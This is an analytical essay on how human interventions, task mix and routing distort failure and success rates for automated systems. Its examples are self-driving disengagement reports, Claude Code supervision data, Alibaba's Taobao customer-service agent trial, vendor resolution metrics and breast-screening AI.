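If a system makes a mistake in 10% of its tasks, a careful watcher who steps in for 90% of the mistakes and in 10% of the other tasks has an intervention rate of 9% + 9% = 18%. A relaxed watcher who steps in for 50% of the mistakes and in 1% of the other tasks has a rate of 5% + 0.9% = 5.9%. The careful watcher's rate is about three times as high, although the system and tasks are the same. The relaxed watcher leaves mistakes uncorrected in 5% of all tasks, compared with 1% for the careful one.

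Adjusting for difficulty cannot remove this effect, because the two people watched identical tasks.

California's test drivers could largely decide for themselves when to take over. Dixit and colleagues write that companies told drivers to take over as often as they felt necessary, including to make the ride more comfortable. Vogt said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car could have managed by itself.

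Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers took over more often per mile in months when the system gave up control more often, with a correlation of 0.73. They interpret this as a loss of trust, with drivers stepping in sooner after they have seen the system fail. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz separated the two kinds of disengagement, and their rates were so far apart that the difference between the companies could produce much of the correlation. Difficult streets would also raise both kinds of disengagement.

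Google's partial remedy was to simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. For its 2015 report, it simulated 69 disengagements by drivers and found that 13 would have ended in a collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applied the same idea to 6.1 million miles, counting every real or simulated contact between a Waymo car and something else.

Adding real and simulated contacts is sensible because the total then depends much less on the driver. If a cautious driver prevents a real contact by taking over, it is counted as a simulated one, and unnecessary takeovers aren't counted. However, the result relies on the company's own simulator and its assumptions about what other road users would have done. The earlier the driver takes over, the more the result depends on those assumptions.

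For other systems, reviewers could check a random sample of tasks, including some in which nobody stepped in. They would judge which interventions were necessary and look for mistakes that the watcher missed. In the example, they would find necessary interventions in 9% of the careful watcher's tasks and missed mistakes in 1%. For the relaxed watcher, each figure would be 5%. For both watchers, the two figures add up to the true rate of 10%.

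### California's new rules

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that replace the disengagement reports (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included precautionary and routine interventions.

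Companies and the regulator may never have agreed on what to count as a disengagement. The DMV now says the old rule covered any deactivation of the automated system. Waymo said in 2020 that California's definition covered only certain safety-relevant disengagements, and in 2015 Google reported driver takeovers only when safety required the driver to take over. A company that followed the wider definition would have reported a higher rate for that reason alone.

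The new requirement covers only takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or loss of ability that prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies must report all of these takeovers monthly, whatever their simulations predict. For each one, they must give the time, the cause from a standard list, and the coordinates to four decimal places (within about ten meters).

The DMV will also collect data on hard braking, which it proposed to define by how sharply the car slows down. Sensors can record hard braking without anyone deciding to step in, so the counts depend much less on the person watching the car, though a driver who takes over early can still prevent some of it.

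But the rules still do not require companies to report miles by road type. The text published by the California DMV separates each car's miles only by whether the testing permit was for driverless cars or cars with a test driver. Outsiders could learn almost exactly where a system failed, but not how far the company's cars drove on similar streets without failing. Requiring monthly miles for a few classes of road would provide that information, and the companies must already have the data, since they know where their cars are.

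### Supervising Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user. An interruption is an intervention in the middle of a turn. A session is a longer piece of work that can contain many turns.

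By default, users must approve each action before Claude Code takes it, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. If interruptions were treated as failures, Claude Code's failure rate would seem almost twice as high for the more experienced users.

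Anthropic explains the increase by a difference in how the two groups supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. A new user who refuses to approve a bad action is also intervening, but the refusal prevents an interruption that would have been counted. Anthropic adds that experienced users may give Claude Code harder tasks, so supervision and task mix could both contribute to the increase.

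Many interruptions are not responses to a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In at least 19%, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they needed.

Claude Code can also stop and ask for help, much as a test car can give up control. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. If a new version asks more questions, users may interrupt less even though they spend as much time helping as before. A fair comparison should therefore report both user interruptions and Claude Code's requests for clarification.

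People are sometimes less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic also studied individual actions, such as running a command, by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, so using human involvement to measure difficulty would rank the simplest tasks as harder. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users who supervise less.

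### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per Claude Code session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3, between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled.

The success rate is stronger evidence than the intervention figures. Anthropic used Claude to sort the sessions into four categories of complexity, and the success rate is stratum-specific because it covers only the hardest category. The intervention figures are averages per session with no adjustment for complexity, so a change in the tasks could have affected them.

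Suppose that complex sessions needed eight interventions each and simple ones needed two, in both months. The average would have fallen from 5.4 to 3.3 if the share of complex sessions had dropped from 57% to 22%, with no improvement in the agent. It is perhaps more likely that the share of complex sessions rose, since Anthropic suggests that people may be attempting more ambitious tasks over time. In that case, the 39% drop understates the improvement. Publishing the number of sessions and interventions in each of the four categories would settle the question, as far as the categories are reliable.

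Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty for turn length, which depends on the models, the users, their tasks and the product. It writes, "We can't measure these changes in isolation", and says its figures show only the net result. The same applies to interventions. The staff also had four more months to learn how to write clear requests and when to leave the agent alone.

The amount of work in each unit of exposure can also change. If an agent used to need ten turns for a task and now needs five, and the user still interrupts once, the interruption rate has doubled from 10% to 20% of turns, but the rate per task is unchanged. This is a good reason to prefer tasks as the unit, although users may also start to put more into each task.

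### Splitting a change into mix and performance

When we know the interventions in each category, we can calculate how much of a change comes from the mix of tasks using Kitagawa's formula, which we used earlier to divide the gap between Italy and China. For the mix part, we multiply each category's change in share by its average rate over the two dates. For the performance part, we multiply its change in rate by its average share. Here is an invented example in which an agent gets better at everything.

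| | Share of tasks, before | Share of tasks, after | Intervention rate, before | Intervention rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 50% | 5% | 4% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 12% | 17% |

The crude rate rises by 5 percentage points, which the formula divides as follows:

Mix: 4.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) + 35 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −1.35 + 10.5 = +9.15 points

Performance: 0.65 × (4 − 5) + 0.35 × (30 − 40) = −0.65 − 3.5 = −4.15 points

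The harder mix added 9.15 points, and better performance removed 4.15. The mix matters much more here than it did for Devin because hard tasks needed help eight times as often as easy ones at the start.

The formula uses averages because the size of the improvement depends on the mix. With the old mix, the new rates would have lowered the crude rate by 2.8 points, from 12% to 9.2%. With the new mix, they lowered it by 5.5 points, from the 22.5% that the old rates would have given to 17%. Kitagawa's 4.15 points is the average of the two. The average is reasonable for describing the past, but a team that expects to keep the new mix should use 5.5.

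The formula does not separate better performance from less careful watching. If the agent had not improved but users had begun to step in three quarters as often on hard tasks, the rate there would also have fallen from 40% to 30%, and 3.5 of the 4.15 points would have come from the change in users' behavior. Following the same users over time helps only if their habits stay the same, and Anthropic's data suggest they change. It is safer to check a sample of sessions for mistakes that users missed.

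### Grading tasks before the agent starts

The calculation also requires sorting the tasks into easy and hard without knowing how they turned out. If a task counts as hard because the agent needed help, hard tasks will have a high intervention rate by definition. Sorting by session length has a similar problem, because the agent affects how long a session lasts.

One way to measure a task's difficulty is to estimate how long a person would take to do it, as METR, an organization that tests AI systems, does. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that the model Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The agent cannot affect an estimate made in advance. But people and agents find different things hard, and experts may be much faster than beginners. The software bugs discussed earlier include 12 that no agent could fix, though human annotators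 expected each to take under an hour. Collecting good estimates for thousands of everyday requests would also take a lot of work.

A classifier, which is a model that reads each task and assigns it to a category, as Claude did for Anthropic's staff, requires far fewer resources. The main danger is that if it sees a whole session, including the agent's errors and the user's corrections, it may grade an easy task as hard because the agent struggled with it. It should see only the original request and the state of the project before work began. Short requests may not contain enough information to judge, though, because "fix the login page" could mean a spelling mistake or a week's work. The same version of the classifier should grade the tasks from both dates, since a newer one may judge difficulty differently.

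We could also count a task as hard if similar tasks in the same project often failed. This can pick up difficulties that people overlook. But past failures also depend on which agent did the work and who supervised it. If a project had weak agents or very strict reviewers, its tasks will look harder than they are.

Updating the grades creates another error. Suppose 100 tasks have the mix and rates from the end of the example, and the 50 hard ones consist of 25 with an intervention rate of 10% and 25 with a rate of 50%. If the team now regrades the first 25 as easy, the rate for easy tasks rises from 4% to 6%, and the rate for hard tasks rises from 30% to 50%. Both strata look worse, although the agent does as well as before on every task. The team should therefore keep the grades fixed for the whole comparison or regrade the old tasks by the new standard.

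All of these methods will put some tasks in the wrong category, and even random errors can badly distort the results. The next table repeats the example with a grader that misplaces the same share of easy and hard tasks at both dates.

| Share of tasks misplaced | Rate for "easy" tasks | Rate for "hard" tasks | Mix part, in points | Performance part, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% → 4.0% | 40.0% → 30.0% | +9.15 | −4.15 |
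| 5% | 5.5% → 5.3% | 33.9% → 28.7% | +7.0 | −2.0 |
| 10% | 5.9% → 6.6% | 29.2% → 27.4% | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| 20% | 7.1% → 9.2% | 22.5% → 24.8% | +2.8 | +2.2 |

If 5% of tasks are in the wrong category, about half of the improvement disappears. If 20% are, the agent seems to have become worse at both easy and hard tasks. As hard tasks become more common, more of them are mislabeled as easy. They make up 6% of the tasks labeled easy at the first date and 20% at the second, so part of the change in mix looks like a change in performance.

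A team can reduce this error by having experts carefully grade a random sample of tasks from each date, without showing them the outcomes. Comparing their grades with the classifier's shows how often it mislabels easy and hard tasks. If those errors don't depend on whether somebody intervened, the team can use them to estimate the true intervention rates for easy and hard tasks from the rates measured with the classifier's labels.

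## Alibaba's customer service: an agent given only the standard cases

Even perfect grading of tasks helps little if the agent never attempts the hard ones. Many companies deliberately give an agent the routine requests and send the rest to people. This often makes sense, but it changes the measured failure rates of both the agent and the people.

Suppose an agent fails 2% of 700 easy tasks and 30% of 300 hard ones. It fails 14 + 90 = 104 of 1,000 tasks, a rate of 10.4%. The company then picks 240 of the hard tasks at random and sends them to people. The agent fails 14 + 18 = 32 of the remaining 760 tasks, so its failure rate falls to 4.2% even though the agent hasn't changed.

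The people fail 15% of their 240 tasks, while the agent would have failed 30% of them. Routing these tasks to people therefore cuts the company's total failures from 104 to 68 (32 by the agent and 36 by the people). But the people's failure rate is much higher than the agent's rate on its own tasks, so a manager who saw only those two rates might give some of the people's work back to the agent, which would increase failures again.

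### Four measures

People can receive a task before the agent starts on it, or take it over partway through. To keep track of both, we need four figures:

- failures among the tasks that the agent finished by itself
- failures among all the tasks that the agent received, including those a person took over, judged by the final outcome
- failures among all arrivals, including tasks that went straight to people
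- the share handed over, meaning the share of the agent's tasks that a person took over

The next table calculates them for the same 1,000 tasks. It assumes that people fail 15% of the hard tasks whenever they receive them.

| | No routing | 240 go to people at the start | 140 at the start, 100 partway | 240 partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures among tasks the agent finished | 10.4% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
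| Failures among tasks the agent received | 10.4% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| Failures among all arrivals | 10.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Share handed over | 0% | 0% | 11.6% | 24.0% |

Coverage, the share of all tasks that the agent handles itself, is 76% in each of the last three columns. The failure rate among all arrivals, which matters most to customers, is also the same in those columns. But it reflects the company more than the agent, since hiring better people would lower it too.

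Some companies count every handover as a failure by the agent. In the column with 100 handovers, the agent would then have failed 132 of the 860 tasks it received, or 15.3%. That seems harsh on an agent that asks for help when it needs it, since one that never asked could easily have a lower failure rate.

### The trial on Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba developed a customer service agent in May 2024. According to the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, a language model sorted the incoming chats. Those about standardized problems, less than 10% of the total, were eligible for the agent, and all others went straight to people.

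A worker supervised each of the agent's chats. One monitoring program checked for signs of frustration, and another for requests beyond the agent's abilities. If either found a problem, the system escalated the chat, meaning the supervisor took over and finished it. Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative.

The trial ran for 17 days, from 15 to 31 August 2024, with 647 workers. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 to work with the agent and 345 to a control group that handled every chat themselves. The data contain 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were eligible. They apparently include the two weeks before the trial, because they cover 15,172 working days and 647 people could have worked at most 10,999 days during the trial.

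Alibaba labeled every chat as eligible or ineligible in both groups, although the agent took no chats from control workers. Wang and colleagues could therefore fairly compare eligible chats started by the agent with eligible chats handled entirely by people. Because workers were randomly assigned to the groups and the routing algorithm ignored their current performance, both groups should have about the same mix of chats within each label.

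Comparing the agent's chats with those that went straight to people would have been much less informative, because the agent handled a different mix of problems. Payment problems made up about 55% of the agent's chats but 7% of all chats during the trial. Problems after a sale, such as refunds, made up about 12% of the agent's chats and 47% of all chats.

Treated workers had 11,507 eligible chats during the trial and control workers had 15,962, or 38 per treated worker and 46 per control worker. Control workers had each worked about 5% more days before the trial, which would explain only part of this gap. The rest may well have a harmless cause, but if the labels worked slightly differently in the two groups, the eligible chats would not be quite the same kind. Comparing the topics of all eligible chats in the two groups would be a useful check.

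### Faster chats, lower ratings

Supervisors took control of 7,541 of the agent's 11,507 chats (65.5%), so the agent finished about a third of the eligible chats by itself, or roughly 2% of all chats. Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current agent could do.

Wang and colleagues estimated the agent's effect by measuring how each worker's results changed from the two weeks before the trial and comparing the changes in the two groups. Repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, which happened after 43% of all chats. The brackets give 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

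| Chats | Duration | Repeat contact, in points | Rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | −15% (−21% to −10%) | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) |
| Ineligible | −1.8% (−3.1% to −0.4%) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) |
| All | −3.1% (−4.5% to −1.8%) | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) |

Eligible chats became shorter, but customers rated them lower. Wang and colleagues describe the effect on repeat contact as limited, which may be too favorable to the agent. Their estimate is compatible with a 5-point increase in repeat contact, and they found an increase of 2.5 points (0.1 to 4.9) when they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day. The evidence from ratings is also limited, because customers rated only 17% of chats.

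The improvement in ineligible chats is more surprising, because the agent did not handle them. Treated workers switched away from these chats less often, presumably because the agent had taken over some of their other work. Their pay may also have contributed, since they earned a quality bonus on ineligible chats but were paid by volume for eligible ones. The time saved per ineligible chat is small, but these chats are so common that they probably account for more than half of the total time saved.

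Routing can therefore change how well people do their own tasks. If we had used the treated workers' ineligible chats as the human benchmark, we would have compared the agent with people it was already helping.

### What happened after a handover

The next table divides the agent's chats by how they ended. The effects compare them with similar chats that control workers handled alone.

| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact, in points | Rating |
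|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 34.5% | −48% (−50% to −45%) | −0.6 (−2.4 to +1.2) | −0.86 (−1.04 to −0.68) |
| Technical escalation | 45.0% | +21% (+17% to +25%) | +0.4 (−1.4 to +2.2) | −0.01 (−0.18 to +0.17) |
| Emotional escalation | 8.4% | +50% (+40% to +61%) | +6.0 (+1.9 to +10.1) | −0.93 (−1.27 to −0.58) |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.1% | +10% (+3% to +17%) | −3.2 (−6.9 to +0.5) | −0.52 (−0.89 to −0.16) |

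(Wang and colleagues give the first time saving as 64.6%, but that is a change in the logarithm of duration. It corresponds to 48%.)

The time saving across all eligible chats was 15%. Alibaba would have found a saving of 48% if it had counted only the chats the agent finished, because every kind of escalated chat took longer than a chat with a person from the start.

These results are weaker evidence than the earlier ones because Alibaba could not randomize escalation. Escalation happens during a chat and depends on the agent, so the agent helps create this stratum too. No control chat had an escalation, so Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats to a control chat with a similar topic, customer and worker, and a first message of similar mood and urgency.

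The first message cannot show who will become angry later. Some customers in the emotional escalations would have become angry even if a person had served them, but their matches include many who stayed calm. The 0.93 drop in their ratings therefore probably overstates the harm done by the agent.

For chats without an escalation, the bias should favor the agent, because the monitoring program had removed many frustrated customers from that group but not from the matched chats. Customers still rated the agent's chats much lower, although they were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's communication style, which seems plausible.

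The trial also casts doubt on the assumption, in the table of 1,000 tasks, that people do equally well no matter when they receive a task. After an emotional escalation, supervisors sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and looked less actively for a solution. Wang and colleagues think workers try less hard once a chat seems beyond rescue. Handing over a task late may therefore be worse than sending it to a person immediately, even though both count as one task the agent did not finish.

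### A stratum with no data

The trial gives good evidence about eligible chats, but suppose Alibaba wanted to know what would happen if the agent took every chat. Direct standardization would give

0.058 × (the agent's rate on eligible chats) + 0.942 × (the agent's rate on ineligible chats)

The agent has no rate on ineligible chats, so we cannot complete the calculation. Indirect standardization still produces a number, but that number compares the agent with people only on eligible chats.

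Epidemiologists call this kind of gap deterministic non-positivity. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of stroke patients who reach hospital more than 24 hours after the stroke. Guidelines exclude them from treatment with clot-dissolving drugs, so we cannot learn from their records how well the drugs would work for them. Collecting more data may fill a stratum that is empty by chance, but not one that a rule keeps empty. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains a closely related problem that machine learning researchers call "selective labels", in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes we can observe.

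Filling the gap with an assumption, as Goodall did when he borrowed a crash ratio for Autopilot, can make the estimated failure rate too low. In the example of 1,000 tasks, suppose people fail 2% of the easy tasks, as the agent does. If we assumed that they were equally good at hard tasks too, we would predict that the agent fails 15% of the hard tasks and 5.9% of all tasks, when it actually fails 30% and 10.4%.

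Having a few hard tasks in the agent's record may not solve the problem either. In the example, the agent kept 60 hard tasks that the company chose at random, so their 30% failure rate is a fair estimate for all 300. But a sensible company would keep the least difficult ones for the agent. If the agent fails 10% of those 60 and would fail 35% of the other 240, its true failure rate on hard tasks is still 30%, but direct standardization would use the 10% and give an overall rate of 4.4%.

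### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the missing tasks, we can still calculate the best and worst possible results. If *c* is the agent's coverage and *r* is its failure rate on the tasks it handles, its failure rate on all tasks must lie between

c × r and c × r + (1 − c)

The agent would succeed at every missing task at the lower bound and fail every one at the upper bound. The bounds differ by 1 − c, the share of tasks missing.

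Suppose the company sends all 300 hard tasks to people, and the agent fails 14 of the 700 easy ones. If it had handled all 1,000, it would have failed between 14 and 314, or 1.4% to 31.4%. A million tasks with the same mix would give the same percentage range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates this problem from sampling error because only sampling error shrinks as the data grow.

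For Alibaba, the bounds are so wide that they are almost useless. We can take 43% as the repeat-contact rate for chats the agent finished alone, because their rate hardly differed from that of similar chats handled by people. If the agent had finished every eligible chat alone, the rate could have been anywhere from 15% to 80%. For all chats, eligible or not, it could have been from 1% to 99%.

The same method works for ratings. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies it to reviewer-paper pairings that never took place, by filling in the lowest and highest scores the questionnaire allowed. With Alibaba's five-point scale and 94.2% of chats missing, the bounds for the average rating would be 3.8 points apart on a scale that spans only 4.

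Bounds this wide have never been popular. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but later thought the results were too wide to be useful. Manski answers that a wide range accurately reflects how little we know, and that we can narrow it by adding assumptions, though this makes the conclusions less credible.

For example, if we assume that the agent does no better on hard tasks than on easy ones, the lower bound rises from 1.4% to 2.0%. If we also assume that it fails hard tasks at most three times as often as people do, the upper bound falls from 31.4% to 14.9%. The first assumption is fairly safe, but the second accounts for nearly all of the narrowing, and nothing in the agent's record supports it.

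### Collecting the missing evidence

The best remedy is to send a random fraction of the hard tasks to the agent, if failures there are cheap and easy to put right. Suppose the company sends it 30 of the 300. At the true rate, it would fail 9 of them. People would have failed 4 or 5 of the same tasks, so the experiment costs the company about 4 or 5 extra failures. Its estimate of the overall rate would be

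0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4%

with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. That is already much narrower than the worst-case bounds, and with ten times as many tasks of each kind the interval would be about 9% to 12%.

The company has to record which tasks it chose at random. If it mixes these tasks with hard tasks that the agent received because they looked manageable, the estimate will be too low again. It can also leave tasks that are too dangerous out of the experiment and calculate bounds for those alone. If 50 of the 300 hard tasks are too dangerous, the worst-case range shrinks from 30 points to 5, plus the sampling error.

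Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, study systems that can decline to answer. They show that if a system always declines certain cases, nobody can work out how it would do across all cases. They suggest that outside auditors require a small chance of an answer in every case, at a level agreed with the vendor.

One of the paper's experiments shows the effect of routing on real data by giving a single image classifier two thresholds for declining to answer. Both versions made the same underlying predictions, but the more cautious one answered for 20 percentage points fewer of the images and scored 0.06 higher (out of 1) on those it answered.

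If even a few failures would be unacceptable, the company can run the agent in the background on the hard tasks while people make the actual decisions. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, give the example of a website that sends some posts to human moderators. The website can also run its model on those posts and compare the two decisions for each one. This works well when a task has one answer that somebody can check later. In breast screening, for example, researchers know the outcome of every case, so they can compare performance at any level of coverage.

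It works less well for customer service. The agent can draft a reply to the customer's first message, and experts can grade it. But the customer answers the person instead, so nobody finds out how the agent's conversation would have continued. Customers also can't get angry at an agent they never see, and angering customers was one of the main ways Alibaba's agent failed.

Some companies have only the agent's results on the tasks it kept and people's results on the rest. Palomba and colleagues show that the two can still be compared near the routing threshold. Suppose a program scores each task's difficulty from 0 to 100 and sends those scoring 70 or more to people. Tasks scoring 69 and 71 should be almost equally hard. If the agent fails 20% of tasks just below the threshold and people fail 12% just above it, people's failure rate on tasks of that difficulty is probably about 8 percentage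 points lower. The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 70, and the result does not apply to a task that scores 95.

Finally, a company can limit its claim to the tasks the agent receives, as Wang and colleagues do by reporting eligible chats separately. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that restricting the data changes the question and limits the answer to the group that remains. The company should therefore publish the eligibility rule with the result and report any change to the rule, because a wider rule would change the agent's task mix.

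### "Resolution", "containment" and "deflection"

Companies that sell customer service agents usually quote a success rate, which is affected by the same routing problem. These rates have similar names but differ in what counts as a success and which conversations are left out.

Containment is the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person, including those where the customer gives up. *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), a report by the US Postal Service's inspector general, examined an automated phone line whose containment rate had risen from 62% to 78% in about three years. The Postal Service counted callers who hung up before a transfer as contained, even if their problem was unsolved, so the inspector general judged the rate overstated. The rise could reflect better service, more people hanging up, or both.

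Deflection can be an even looser measure. According to *Reporting metrics & attributes* for Fin, a support agent sold by the software company Intercom, the deflection rate includes customers who left before getting an answer or after reacting badly to one. The resolution rate is stricter, but it includes "assumed" resolutions, in which the customer left without complaining or asking for a person.

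Intercom changed the denominator of its resolution rate in the summer of 2026. The rate now leaves out conversations in which Fin was active but had no opportunity to answer, for example because the customer's company had told it to pass that topic to a person. In Intercom's example of 1,000 conversations, Fin was active in 750, had a chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The change raises the resolution rate from 250 / 750 = 33% to 250 / 500 = 50%, while the share of all conversations that Fin resolved stays at 25%.

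The new rate is a reasonable measure of how well Fin handles the conversations it answers, but companies can now raise it by routing harder conversations to people. Suppose 100 of the 500 conversations are billing disputes, and Fin resolves 10 of them. If the company sends all billing disputes to people, the resolution rate rises from 50% to 240 / 400 = 60%, while the share of all conversations that Fin resolves falls from 25% to 24%. Intercom calls this share the automation rate, and it is safer to watch because its denominator includes every conversation.

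Zendesk, a competitor, changed what counts as a success. Its system waits 72 hours for the customer to follow up, and then a language model judges whether the agent solved the problem. Zendesk calls a conversation "verified" if it passes this check and "contained" if it does not. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), only verified conversations counted towards the automated resolution rate before 18 May 2026. Both kinds have counted since, though Zendesk still charges only for verified ones. With 400 verified and 200 contained conversations out of 1,000, the change would raise the rate from 40% to 60%.

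Alibaba's trial shows that such figures can differ widely for a single agent. The third row is again based on the assumption that 43% of customers came back.

| Success rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No handover, among chats the agent received | 3,966 / 11,507 | 34% |
| The same, leaving out technical escalations | 3,966 / 6,328 | 63% |
| No handover and no repeat contact within seven days | 0.57 × 3,966 / 11,507 | 20% |
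| No handover, among all chats | 0.345 × 5.8% | 2% |

The 63% figure goes further than Intercom's rule, because Alibaba's agent had usually started helping before a technical escalation. A company could still defend the figure if it considered those chats outside the agent's job.

Repeat contact is a good check on assumed resolutions, but the rate depends on which conversations are in the denominator. Fin's recontact rate divides by all conversations rather than only the resolved ones. If Fin resolves 250 of 1,000 conversations and 50 of those customers return within a day, a fifth of the resolutions did not last, but the recontact rate is only 5%. A one-day window will also miss many customers whom Alibaba's seven-day window would catch.

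Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* reports an average resolution rate of 76% across 12,000 customers, up from 23% at launch. Figures under the new definition go back only to October 2025, so the 23% almost certainly uses the old one. Fin's customers and their questions have also changed. The same page warns that resolving 85% of password resets is a different achievement from resolving 65% of all requests, and that caution also applies to comparing the 76% with the 23%.

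One customer on that page, the software company Lightspeed, involves Fin in 99% of conversations, and Fin resolves 65% to 72% of those, or about 64% to 71% of all conversations. A company with the average resolution rate of 76% that involved Fin in only half of its conversations would have a higher resolution rate than Lightspeed, but Fin would resolve only 38% of all its conversations. If that company gave Fin every conversation, the worst-case bounds on the share resolved would be 38% and 88%, so Fin could do better or worse there than at Lightspeed.

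A company choosing between two agents can avoid most of these difficulties by randomly dividing its own incoming conversations between them. It should then count every conversation, including those the agents pass to a person, and check how many customers come back within a week.

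## Breast screening: when the system leaves uncertain scans to radiologists

Alibaba could not tell how its agent would have handled the chats that went straight to people. Breast screening is easier to study because researchers can run a system on archived scans whose outcomes they already know.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) evaluates a system that leaves uncertain scans to radiologists. The Berlin company Vara made the system and funded the study. In German screening, two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference discusses it. Vara's system gives each scan a score from 0 to 1. It marks scans below a lower threshold as normal and scans above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers those in between to a radiologist.

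The results below come from two screening sites that supplied no scans for developing the system. The sites had 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans, which the researchers weighted to match ordinary screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers marked as suspicious, and specificity is the share of normal scans marked as normal.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, all scans | 87.2% | 93.4% |
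| The system, all scans | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| The system on confident scans, a radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The system alone did worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the combination did better than either.

### Confident and uncertain scans

We can calculate where the improvement came from using the published figures, because the combination used the system's decisions on scans where it was confident and the radiologist's decisions on the uncertain ones. Of every 100 cancers, the system caught 2.6 more than the radiologist among the scans where it was confident and 5.2 fewer among the uncertain ones.

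We can also estimate specificity separately for the confident and uncertain groups. The system correctly marked 63.0% of normal scans as normal. The researchers had set the upper threshold so that about 2% of normal scans would exceed it. If that also held at the two new sites, about 65% of normal scans fell into the confident group and 35% into the uncertain group.

| Specificity | Confident scans | Uncertain scans | All scans |
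|---|---|---|---|
| System | 96.9% | 80.9% | 91.3% |
| Radiologist | 95.5% | 89.4% | 93.4% |
| Combination | 96.9% | 89.4% | 94.3% |

The uncertain scans were harder for the radiologists too, so comparing the system's 96.9% on the scans it decided itself with the radiologists' 93.4% on all scans overstates its advantage. That comparison gives a difference of 3.5 points, but the difference was about 1.4 points when both were measured on the same scans.

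For the confident scans, Leibig and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve rather than sensitivity and specificity. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal scan. It was 0.951 for all scans and 0.982 for the confident ones. Some increase is almost automatic, because leaving out the middling scores removes many of the pairs the system is most likely to put in the wrong order.

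The archive also included only cancers that screening had found, so the radiologist's 87.2% is a share of what two readers found together. If both readers had missed a cancer, the system's score didn't rise if it spotted the cancer or fall if it missed it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British scans with 39 months of follow-up. In that study, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7% and the system's was 54.1%. Most of the gap between 43.7% and 87.2% probably comes from counting cancers that were found later.

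### Error against coverage

The 63% of scans marked as normal comes from one choice of thresholds. Leibig and colleagues kept the upper threshold fixed and moved the lower one, raising the share marked as normal from 44.5% to 73.8%. Sensitivity fell from 91.0% to 88.3%, and specificity rose from 93.3% to 95.2%.

A curve of error against coverage shows the results for every threshold. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes how to draw one for cervical screening. We rank the cases by the system's confidence, keep the most confident share and calculate

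error at a given coverage = errors among the cases kept / number of cases kept

We then lower the confidence threshold to keep more cases, and repeat until we have kept them all. If the system's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the curve will be roughly flat at the overall error rate. If the system is more accurate when it is more confident, the error rate starts low and rises with coverage.

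Here is an invented example in which two systems read the same 1,000 scans.

| Coverage | Errors, system A | Error rate, A | Errors, system B | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1.0% | 6 | 3.0% |
| 40% | 6 | 1.5% | 14 | 3.5% |
| 60% | 16 | 2.7% | 24 | 4.0% |
| 80% | 40 | 5.0% | 40 | 5.0% |
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 80 | 8.0% |

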